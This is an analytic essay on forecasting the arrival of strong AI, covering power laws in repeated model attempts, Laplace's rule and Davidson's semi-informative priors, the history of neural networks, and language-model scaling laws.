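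A count can't literally be infinite when the list of answers is finite. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens, so at most 151,642 can rank above the correct one. With that limit, the mean in the example of evenly spread problems would be 11.5. Zhan and colleagues treat a count as infinite when it approaches the number of attempts needed to try everything. Gomes and colleagues make a similar approximation for timetables, but the number of possibilities there grows exponentially with the size of the problem and no real search gets through them all, whereas a computer can go through 151,643 tokens in an instant. Zhan and colleagues also fitted their decay rates only to counts between 10 and 100, because the data scattered beyond that.

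Coding results look very different when models actually make repeated attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 164 short programming problems that Zhan and colleagues had also used, with up to 100 attempts at each problem. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts fell as 1/k^0.34, which corresponds to a decay rate of 1.34 and an infinite mean. The two larger models solved almost everything within a few attempts, so too few unsolved problems remained to measure a decay rate. One of them has about 20 billion parameters, a fifty-millionth of the 10^18 in the forecast for coding. These problems are easy, as were those used to make the forecast.

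That 20-billion-parameter model reasons in writing before it answers, so its success also counts against the assumption that methods stay fixed while models grow. Zhan and colleagues noticed that newer models beat older ones of the same size, but they used this only to justify their optimistic straight line, although algorithmic progress can raise ability without any growth in size. They correctly expected one such method, reinforcement learning, to work for mathematics and coding. It lets a model try problems and trains it on what succeeds, so it needs less computation when fewer attempts fail first, and failures were already fewer in those two fields. Its success there is a good reason to doubt that progress must wait 30 years for a larger network.

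Even a perfect forecast of hardware would have given the wrong date, because models became good at mathematics and coding without the millionfold increase in size that the forecast assumed. Assumptions about computing still move the date by decades in either direction. At the rate of Moore's law, the increase would take 30 years. If model size had grown as fast as training compute has recently, fivefold a year, it would take under nine. But larger networks generally need more data as well. If data grow in proportion to parameters, the computing required grows with the square of the model's size, and the wait becomes 17 years at the faster rate or 60 by Moore's law.

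### Rare but very long searches

The failure counts do have heavy tails. Zhan and colleagues attribute these to what physicists call criticality, in which a tiny change can have huge effects, as when one more grain of sand starts an avalanche. A small change to a legal or mathematical question can likewise change the whole answer. Avalanche sizes in the researchers' simulated sandpiles follow a power law, as the failure counts do. From this, they infer that AI models recall memorised answers and search outward from them without understanding the task.

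A mixture of easy and hard problems is enough to produce a power law, as the example of evenly spread problems shows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with real attempts at 128 competition problems. On each problem, the chance that a model had still not succeeded fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it should if p, the chance of success on each attempt, is fixed. Averaged over all the problems, it fell only as a power law, because a few problems with a tiny p came to account for most of the remaining failures. The resemblance to sandpiles is therefore weak evidence about whether a model understands anything.

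Those few problems matter to anyone paying for attempts. At Llama's exponent of 0.34, someone who works on each problem until it is solved gets only about 27% more solutions from twice as many attempts. Meir and colleagues prove that, for independent attempts, it is better to move on after every failure and come back later. On a set of real software faults, this gave the same number of solutions with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. Gomes and colleagues got similar gains by restarting a single search whenever it ran long, because their long runs came from unlucky early choices. Neither method makes a hard problem easier. If strong AI is a hard problem, researchers can gain by abandoning a bad approach early, but not if every approach has a tiny chance of success.

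The expected wait can be finite even when the expected number of attempts is infinite. With exponential growth, the wait depends on the logarithm of the number of attempts, and that logarithm has a finite mean even under these power laws. If attempts doubled every two years and the share of tasks still unsolved fell with more attempts as it did for Llama on the programming problems, that share would eventually halve about every six years. But strong AI has to manage virtually every cognitive task. Getting from half of the tasks unsolved to one in a hundred would take 100,000 times as many attempts, or about 33 years of doubling. A better model can get there much sooner by raising p on the hard tasks, as the two larger models did on the problems that were hard for Llama.

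## What seventy years without strong AI imply

Zhan and colleagues counted the failures of single models on single problems, but other forecasters have counted those of the whole field. AI research began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, whose organisers hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. If each year since then counts as one attempt at strong AI, all seventy attempts have failed. People often cite this record as evidence that strong AI is far off, but how well it supports that conclusion depends on what someone should have expected in 1956.

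Forecasters who work this way deliberately ignore nearly everything else known about AI, including how well current systems perform. This gives them a prior, which they can then revise using other evidence.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success, and assumed that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The example of evenly spread problems in the previous section used the same assumption, so the chance that the first n trials all fail is again 1/(n+1). The chance that the first n + m trials all fail is 1/(n+m+1). After n failures, m more failures therefore have a chance of (n+1)/(n+m+1), and the chance of a success somewhere in those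 m trials is

m/(n+m+1)

By the end of 2020, 64 years of attempts had failed to produce strong AI, which puts the chance of achieving it in the next 16 years, up to 2036, at 16/81, or 20%. After six more years without success, the chance for the decade to 2036 is 10/81, or 12%.

The rule gives absurd results near the start. When n is zero, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 10/11 (91%) chance within the first ten. Nobody at Dartmouth should have been that confident, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

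The results also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (2022) gives the example of two seismologists studying a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One counts the decade as a single failed trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%. The other counts it as ten failed one-year trials and gets 48%.

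Sevilla and Erdil repair this by letting the trials shrink until time is continuous. If T years have passed without a success, the chance of none in the next t years is then

1/(1 + t/T)

which gives the seismologists an even chance of an earthquake. For strong AI in 2020 it gives a chance of success by 2036 of 16/80, almost the same as 16/81. The length of a trial matters a lot when few trials have failed and very little after 64.

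The repair doesn't help with the early years, because after one day of research the formula gives an even chance of success on the second day. The median remaining wait always equals the time already spent, so the median date for strong AI would have been 1996 in 1976 and is now 2096. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is a poor guide when the observation period has been short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

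### Dating the moment when the way becomes clear

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, arrived at a more general version of this formula. Suppose the only thing you know is that researchers have already spent T years without success. Probabilities have no units, so the chance that they will still be waiting when the total reaches c times T can depend only on c. Call this chance g(c). To wait six times as long, they must first wait twice as long and then three times as long again, so g(6) = g(2) × g(3), and the same holds for any other pair of numbers. A decreasing function can have this property only if it is a power of c. The chance of still waiting at time x is therefore

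(T/x)^v

for some positive number v. This is a Pareto distribution, the same kind of power law that described long runs of failure in AI models. With v equal to 1, it is Sevilla and Erdil's formula.

The argument from units doesn't determine v. Fallenstein and Mennen also derived the distribution from Laplace's rule, assuming a constant but unknown hazard rate. Their remaining argument linked it to stable distributions, which are the distributions that sums of many independent quantities can approach. All of these except the bell curve have Pareto-like tails.

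Fallenstein and Mennen used the distribution to estimate when researchers would have a clear idea of how much more progress strong AI required, not when strong AI would arrive. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway, rather than when it will take off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein was a research associate, quotes the comparison in its announcement *New Paper*.

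This is a sensible choice of event. In 2013 anyone could see that strong AI would not arrive within the year, so a curve that puts the highest probability on the immediate future was clearly wrong for strong AI itself. It was much harder to rule out that somebody would have the decisive idea within the year. Once someone has that idea, researchers have something close to a systematic method, and the remaining work can be scheduled.

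Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people should put more emphasis on short-term strategies than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median. With 1956 as the start and v = 1, the median wait in 2013 was 57 years, but the chance that the way to build strong AI would become clear within ten years was 10/67, or 15%. For a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years, the chance would be under 1%.

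### A prior with some information in it

Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), kept Laplace's approach but replaced its assumption of complete ignorance. Davidson was a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy. His target is strong AI that costs no more than a person doing the same work, and he asks what someone should believe who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI and that it has not yet succeeded. The calculation needs four inputs:

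- **Start date.** Failures before this date don't count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- **Definition of a trial.** This may be a calendar year or some amount of research or computing.
- **First-trial probability, f.** This is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule makes it 1/2.
- **Virtual successes, v.** This number sets how firmly the forecaster holds to f. It is as if they had already seen v successes in v/f imaginary trials.

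After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(1/f + n/v)

If f is 1/100, for example, and 50 trials fail, the chance that the next trial succeeds falls to 1/150 when v is 1, to 1/600 when v is 0.1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson thought that 50 failures should lower a starting chance of 1/100 somewhat, but not sixfold, and he preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

His central case for calendar years has f at 1/300 and v at 1. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail is

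363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

so the chance of strong AI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

The 64 failures lowered this figure only slightly. With the same f and no failures, the chance would have been 16/315, or 5%. A forecaster who starts out expecting a wait of centuries learns almost nothing from decades of failure. The record of failure matters only to people who were very optimistic at the start, as in Laplace's rule, where the chance of success in a given year starts at 50% and falls to 1/66 after 64 failures. Davidson concludes that past failures are not enough to support a chance below about 5% by 2036, which has to come mainly from a belief that strong AI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

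Choosing an earlier start date does little to strengthen the argument from past failure. If every year since 5000 BC counted equally, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, nearly seven thousand years of failure would leave a chance of only 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, all the years before 1956 amount to only 139 modern ones, and the chance falls from 4% to 3%.

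Almost everything therefore depends on f, which Davidson estimated from four groups of comparable achievements.

| Comparison | Reasoning | Yearly chance at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | about 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020 | A higher chance would imply too many revolutions each decade | below 1/100 |
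| Past developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' data on how long they stayed open | about 1/170 |

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak. The eleven successes are a biased sample because fields that failed to reach their goals come to mind less easily, and he chose 1/300 partly to allow for that. Mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble strong AI the least. He thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the framework, also says that the choice of comparisons greatly affects the result.

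### Counting percentages instead of years

The calculation so far gives every calendar year the same weight, even though AI had a handful of researchers in 1956 and tens of thousands by 2020. Davidson therefore tried defining trials by amounts of research and computing instead. This part of his work bears most directly on exponential trends because it estimates how much growth in these resources improves the chance of success.

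An obvious unit is one researcher working for one year. Davidson rejected it because it gives implausible forecasts when the number of researchers grows exponentially. If total researcher-years grow by 11% a year, the past year accounts for about a tenth of all the work done so far. With v equal to 1, the chance of success next year then settles at about 10% and stays there while the growth continues, even after a thousand years of failure. The forecaster would also have to believe in advance that success was much more likely in one particular span of a few decades than before or after it, which doesn't suit someone who has no idea how hard the problem is.

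He instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000. He derived this from a standard model in the economics of research:

dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers, and δ a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present work. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, ideas are getting harder to find. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate, which implies that φ is below 1. Writing R for the total of researcher-years so far, the solution is

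A = k·R^(1/(1−φ))

where k is another constant. Each 1% increase in R then produces a fixed percentage increase in A. With φ at 0.5, for instance, A rises by 2%. Davidson's last step is to assume that every 1% increase in A is equally likely to be the one that yields strong AI, and it follows that every 1% increase in R is too.

Whether to measure research effort in absolute amounts or in percentages depends on how uncertain we are about the difficulty of strong AI. Using absolute amounts implicitly assumes that we know the difficulty to within an order of magnitude or so. Percentages allow for the possibility that the work required is ten, a thousand or a million times what researchers have done already.

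Exponential growth also matters much less when progress is measured in percentages. A quantity that grows at a steady rate goes through the same number of 1% increases every year. If each 1% increase in resources counts as a trial, exponential growth produces a constant number of trials per year, and faster growth only makes that constant larger.

### How much growth shortens the wait

To link the two kinds of trial, Davidson assumed that counting trials by calendar year gives the right answer for a field growing at a typical rate. He took that rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014. AI has grown faster, with peer-reviewed papers rising by about 11% a year in his preferred source. At that rate, each year counts as about two and a half times as many trials as it would in a typical field.

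The 64 failed years up to 2020 then count as about 160 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The chance of strong AI by 2036 becomes

40/(300 + 160 + 39) = 40/499

or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years. It doesn't rise by the full factor of two and a half because growth works in both directions. It speeds up the search from now on, but it also means that more of the search has already failed.

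If AI research had grown at any steady rate since 1956, however high, the past failures and the future trials would increase in proportion. Under the same formula, the chance by 2036 would approach 16/80, or 20%, without ever exceeding it. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the same figure for somebody who knows nothing about growth. To get a higher figure, a forecaster has to claim either that growth will be faster in future than it has been or that the early failures should not count.

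In 2020, the median forecast was a wait of another 363 years if each calendar year counts as a trial, or about 185 years if research grows at 11% a year for as long as necessary. The second figure overstates how much growth shortens the wait, since 185 years of such growth would multiply the number of researchers by more than two hundred million. Even so, growth helps far less in this search, whose difficulty is unknown, than in the worked example at the start. That example assumed a known number of attempts, and doubling the rate of attempts every two years cut the wait from a billion years to 57.

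Computing has grown much faster than the number of researchers, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run to date. He started from the amount of computing one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by 11 powers of ten and training GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, so the computing used had grown by nearly 18 powers of ten.

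Davidson then had to convert growth in computing into an equivalent amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given score on ImageNet 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research had roughly doubled over the same period. He therefore counted five doublings of computing as one doubling of research. On this scale, a tenfold increase in computing counts as about 11 years of work in a typical field, and the whole increase since 1956 counts as about 194 years.

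For the years to 2036, he expected computing to become 100 times cheaper and considered two levels of spending on the largest run. If spending reached $100 million, computing would grow by another 3.3 powers of ten, worth 37 typical years, and the chance of strong AI would be 7%. If spending reached $100 billion, the growth would be worth about 70 typical years and the chance would be 12%. The exchange rate between computing and research matters as much as the spending. With the lower budget, the chance is 13% if one doubling of computing is worth as much as a doubling of research, but only 4% if it takes ten doublings of computing to match one of research.

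The average of the two budgets is just under 10%, but three further methods raise Davidson's central figure for computing to 15%. These methods use estimates of the computing in brains and in evolution, and one of them spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude. Two of them count failures only from the point when a training run first exceeded the computing a human brain does in two weeks, which he put at 10^21 FLOP. Very few attempts had failed since then. So exponential growth does not fully explain the often quoted rise from 4% to 15%, and about a third of the final figure depends on these extra methods and the earlier failures they leave out.

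| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the combined figure, Davidson gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that strong AI can never be built. He then adjusted the weights for the failures so far. He illustrates this with a red button that makes a popping sound on 80% of presses if a hidden coin landed heads and on 1% if it landed tails. If the first press is silent, the chance of heads drops from 50% to 17%. Similarly, forecasts that made strong AI likely by 2020 should lose weight because it had not been built by then. His central estimate for 2100 is only 20%, because he expected growth in research and spending to slow after 2036.

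A comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues for a much earlier date. If the number of people who think about the question grows exponentially until strong AI arrives, half of them live within the last doubling, so a randomly chosen one should expect it soon. With growth of 11% a year, the median wait would be under seven years. This is the same observation selection reasoning that came up in the discussion of evolution. It also brings back the unit that Davidson rejected, because it counts each observer like a researcher-year. The argument would have seemed just as convincing in 1980. Its defenders can reply that most people who ever use it will be right, because most of them live shortly before strong AI arrives, but this assumes that the growth continues until then.

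### When several breakthroughs are needed

In all these calculations, strong AI arrives in a single step. But it may take several, because strong AI is defined as a system that can do virtually any cognitive task. Such a system must do well at vision, language, planning and much else, and each might need its own breakthrough.

Davidson modelled this by giving each breakthrough its own separate prior and multiplying the chances. Suppose there are two. For a fair comparison, he kept the chance of strong AI within the first 100 years at 25%, which means that each breakthrough needs a first-trial probability of about 1/100 instead of 1/300. The chance that both happen in the first year is then only one in ten thousand. By 2020 each has a 39% chance of having happened, so the chance that both have is 15%. By 2036 these figures are 45% and 20%. Given that strong AI had not arrived by 2020, the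 chance that it arrives by 2036 is

(0.200 − 0.154)/(1 − 0.154) = 5.4%

compared with 4.2% for a single step. With a hundred breakthroughs it is 6.9%.

Assuming more obstacles raises the estimated chance of success by 2036 because the total probability for the first century is fixed. Requiring several breakthroughs makes success in the early years almost impossible, which moves probability into the later ones. The forecaster also doesn't know how many breakthroughs are still missing, and perhaps only one is. Davidson found much the same when the steps had to come in a fixed order. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success starts far below the simple model's, overtakes it after about fifty years, and then stays within a factor of about two of it.

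The result reverses if we know which breakthroughs are missing. If several independent problems have each remained unsolved after 64 years of work, we can apply Laplace's rule to each one.

| Breakthroughs known to be missing | All achieved by 2036 | All achieved by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% |

This is the strongest argument for a late date that the method can supply, and it depends heavily on the assumption that breakthroughs are independent. If a thousand breakthroughs were needed and researchers had already made 997, that would suggest the last three were within reach, but the 997 successes make no difference in this calculation. Real breakthroughs in AI have often arrived together, since the same large neural networks improved at translation, programming and mathematics as they grew. When one advance helps with many problems,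 the chances of solving each one should not simply be multiplied.

A similar difficulty affects forecasts that break the path to strong AI into a list of necessary events. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* starts with a 60% chance that people invent the algorithms in time and multiplies it by the chances of further conditions being met. Ten conditions at 60% each would leave 0.6%, so a long list can make almost anything look improbable. One reader objected that the 60% already seemed to allow for the many ways complicated projects go wrong, and that later steps counted some of the same problems again. Multiplication is valid if each figure assumes that all the previous conditions have been met, but people find it hard to maintain that assumption through ten steps.

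### Was there ever a first trial?

Davidson asked several academics to review his work. One of them, Robin Hanson, complains in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text, so that readers have to dig for them. The late start behind the 15% is one assumption that makes a large difference and is easy to miss.

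Another reviewer objected to giving a single probability at all. You would give heads a probability of one half whether you knew a coin was fair or knew nothing about its bias, but you would bet much more readily in the first case. A figure of 8% similarly doesn't show how little anyone should trust it. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% helps somewhat, but it covers only the considerations he thought to include. The formula leaves out wars, bans and changes in government policy, which could alter the chance of success.

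The more basic objection is that research does not consist of trials with a constant chance of success. Critics have used the light bulb as a counterexample. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on electric lighting for centuries with no hope of success, because they lacked batteries, vacuum pumps and the theory of electricity. Early in the nineteenth century, Humphry Davy made an electric light that was too short-lived to be useful. Dozens of inventors produced better ones before Thomas Edison's sold widely, and by then success was close to inevitable. If a search goes like this, its first trial has no chance of success, so a forecast based on that trial's probability is meaningless.

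A constant chance of success per trial describes Edison's search for a filament quite well, because he tested thousands of plant materials with little idea in advance of which would last. But that search was only the last stage of developing the light bulb, after other people had made success possible.

Davidson granted that the assumption is unrealistic but argued that it does little harm. A forecaster can choose a later start date, or use the model with several breakthroughs, which gives almost no chance of success in the first years. His best reply is that anyone who finds the first trial meaningless can instead ask whether a 25% chance of success in the first century of effort is reasonable. Setting f at 1/300 and v at 1 is mathematically the same as choosing a particular curve for the total time required, one that puts 25% of the probability in that century. He expected any other sensible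 curve with the same 25% to change the result for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

This answers the charge of meaninglessness, but it also shows that the calculation adds little. The 4% for 2036 is roughly the 25% for the first century, spread over the years and slightly reduced for the failures so far. A reader who thinks 60% was reasonable in 1956 will get a much higher number, and the calculation can't show which starting estimate is right.

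The light bulb example also suggests that most of the seventy failures may be nearly worthless as evidence. Moravec pointed out that a typical AI program from 1960 to 1990 ran at about a million instructions a second. If strong AI needs anything like the computing power that developers now use, the failures of those decades, like those of the Greek inventors, don't show how hard the problem is on adequate hardware. Starting the count in 2000 raises Davidson's figure for calendar years from 4.2% to 4.8% in the central case, and from 9% to 12% if f is 1/100. The change is modest because he had deducted little for the earlier failures.

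### What the count of failures leaves out

Davidson's calculation leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to human ability and how fast they are improving. He treated the result as a starting point and said people should rely on it less as they become more confident in such evidence. He thought a prior of this kind was unnecessary when progress is easy to measure, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

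In 2021 the excluded evidence was mixed. Surveys of experts and Cotra's estimates gave somewhat earlier dates than his. But AI systems clearly could not run a company, write a novel or do scientific research, which made success within a few years less likely than his formula implied. He suggested adjusting for this by counting the years up to 2025 as further failures, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

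Those years have now passed without strong AI, so the method gives roughly 4.6% today. But it counts every trial that doesn't produce strong AI as a failure, including all those from GPT-3 to the systems of late 2026. A year in which AI learns to do a large part of skilled work therefore counts the same as a year in which it learns nothing. Training runs have also grown about 300-fold since GPT-3, which equals 27 typical years of effort in the computing version of the calculation. That version counts this growth as 27 additional years of failure, even though it made AI more capable.

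Bayes' rule shows roughly how far the missing evidence could move the estimate. A 4.6% chance means odds of about 1 to 21. To update these odds, we multiply them by the probability of seeing today's AI if strong AI arrives by 2036, divided by the probability of seeing it if strong AI arrives later or never. A ratio of 20 would make the odds about even.

A ratio of that size is easy to defend. In Davidson's central case for calendar years, a forecaster in 2026 should still give a nearly 80% chance that strong AI is more than a century away. AI already proves famous conjectures and writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which would be very surprising if strong AI were that distant but is roughly what one would expect to see beforehand if it were due within ten years.

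The best argument for a smaller ratio is Cotton-Barratt's point that one remaining sub-question may account for nearly all the difficulty of a problem. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but Deep Blue's victory turned out to be a poor sign that strong AI was near. Someone who thinks today's systems lack a crucial ingredient, such as the ability to keep learning from experience, can likewise regard their successes as a poor sign. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas current systems do well at many unrelated tasks that nobody designed them for individually. The missing ingredient would therefore have to be something that most skilled intellectual work does not require but the rest does.

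## Neural networks and the hardware they waited for

Neural networks are a good test of whether AI's early failures came from slow computers or missing ideas, because researchers worked on them for more than fifty years before they came to dominate the field. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a parameter that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The leading AI systems of 2026 are all neural networks, yet the basic method for training them was widely known by 1986.

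### From the perceptron to the scaling laws

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron in 1958. Model neurons had already existed for fifteen years, and Rosenblatt added a learning rule that adjusted the perceptron's weights slightly towards the right answer whenever it gave a wrong one. The rule took very little computing. Rosenblatt first ran the perceptron on an IBM 704, which could do about 12,000 additions a second, and it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

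A single layer of trainable weights has a limit that no hardware can remove. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and fires when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. To fire when exactly one input is on, it needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t. If it must not fire when both inputs are off, t must be at least 0, and if it must not fire when both are on, w₁ + w₂ must be at most t. But the first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t, which is at least t, so no such weights exist. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in a 1969 book. For such tasks, p was zero on every attempt, regardless of the computer's speed.

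Extra layers remove the limit, but Rosenblatt's rule could not train them, because it cannot determine which inner weights caused a mistake. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards with the chain rule of calculus, finding in one pass how a small change in each weight would alter the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 by showing that inner layers trained this way come to represent useful concepts. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the general procedure in 1970, and Paul Werbos had applied it to neural networks by 1982.

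In one of the 1986 demonstrations, a network learned family relationships from 100 examples in 1,500 passes. This took roughly 5 × 10^8 operations, which the fastest computer of 1964 could have finished in minutes. Researchers in the 1960s lacked the idea of backpropagation. Without it, a researcher could still measure the effect of each weight by changing it slightly and running the network again, but a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million runs for every adjustment. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as three runs. That reduces the computation by a factor of 20 million, equivalent to nearly fifty years of computing power doubling every two years.

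The network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest had 60 million weights. Allowed five guesses at the label of each photograph, it missed on 15% of the photographs, against 26% for the runner-up. The basic design went back to at least 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. Their network had about 10,000 weights, and a workstation took three days to train it on 7,291 digits. The same workstation would have needed more than 60,000 years to train the 2012 network, which took less than a week to train on two graphics cards made for video games.

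The two cards together did the work about four million times as fast as the workstation. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of only 3,000 between 1989 and 2012. Much of the rest came from the design of graphics chips, which do many multiplications at once. Unlike most programs, neural networks can make use of this. Krizhevsky and colleagues also had a few new training techniques and 1.2 million labelled photographs, a collection that nobody could have assembled before the internet.

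The transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, was a new network design. The best language programs of the time used the LSTM (long short-term memory, from 1997), which reads a text one word after another. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on any other through a mechanism called attention, so a computer can process all the words of a training text at once. Attention dated from 2014, but the team was new in dropping word-by-word reading. Training their larger model took three and a half days on eight graphics processors, or about 2 × 10^19 operations. The two cards of 2012 would have needed nine months for the same training, so hardware that could train a transformer had existed, if barely, for five years.

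In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, reported that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as the computing used to train it grows, and that some of the trends they measured held across seven powers of ten. Other researchers had found similar curves by 2017, but the OpenAI team added a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger network and more text. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed that year and used about 3 × 10^23 operations in training, 13,000 times as many as the larger transformer of 2017.

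### Whether the hardware found the method

In 2012, faster hardware mostly showed that neural networks, an old method, worked. This is the best historical support for expecting computing power to bring strong AI, since the necessary method may already have been published. But people tend to forget the old methods that faster hardware didn't make successful. Programs built from handwritten rules ran on the same faster machines and improved far less. Someone in 1990 could have used Moore's law to estimate when a network with 60 million weights would become affordable, but not to learn whether it would be worth building.

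The transformer is a different case, because its designers chose the idea partly to suit the chips. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can win because it suits the available hardware, whether or not it is the best idea.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a stronger conclusion from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that exploit computing are the most effective "by a large margin". He thought the underlying reason was that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers, he wrote, plan as if the computing they have were fixed, so they improve their programs by building in human knowledge, which helps for a while. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing becomes available,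 and programs that rely on search and learning overtake theirs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that human knowledge had only moved into the design of the network and the choice of data. For instance, designers came up with the idea of having image networks use the same feature detectors across a whole picture. Brooks also objected that such methods use enormous amounts of data and energy. The economist Brad DeLong reposted the essay in 2025 and asked what range of problems the lesson holds for. Sutton himself has doubted that language models are an example of it. In a 2025 interview, he pointed out that they learn from what people have written, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to do better.

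Brooks is right about the human contribution, but his point doesn't contradict Sutton's advice to prefer methods that keep improving as computing grows. Sutton's lesson is hard to use as a forecast because it only helps researchers choose between kinds of method. It doesn't estimate how much computing a general method needs, or how many general methods researchers will have to try.

### What a scaling law states

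A scaling law comes closer to supplying a number. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and their loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave it one chance in ten every time would have a loss of ln 10, or 2.3. The law relates the loss L to the training compute C:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The constants a and α come from fitting a curve to many training runs.

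Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted such a curve to small transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took E to be 1.9 and found α to be 0.093, with a loss of 5.3 at 10^15 FLOP. The largest model in the fit had only 29 million parameters, so the lower rows below are long extrapolations. Those figures give the following losses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
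|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.30 | 1 in 200 |
| 10^20 | 3.07 | 1 in 21 |
| 10^25 | 2.30 | 1 in 10 |
| 10^30 | 2.04 | 1 in 8 |
| Unlimited | 1.90 | 1 in 7 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes about a fifth of the loss that remains above E. Halving that remainder takes about 1,700 times as much computing. Reaching that increase would take 21 years if computing doubled every two years, or under five years at the fivefold annual growth of recent training runs. The exponent depends heavily on the text and on how the program divides it into tokens. A larger study in 2022 found an exponent of 0.154, which means that halving the remainder takes only 90 times as much computing.

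The 2022 study, by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, also corrected the rule for dividing a computing budget between network size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra computing into larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the network and the text should grow in equal proportion. To demonstrate this, they trained a model called Chinchilla, which beat a model four times its size that had used the same computing on less text. For two years, companies that followed the original rule had therefore built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

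A scaling law predicts a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. It has no term for abilities such as writing a working program or proving a theorem, and nobody has derived them from it. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

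Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

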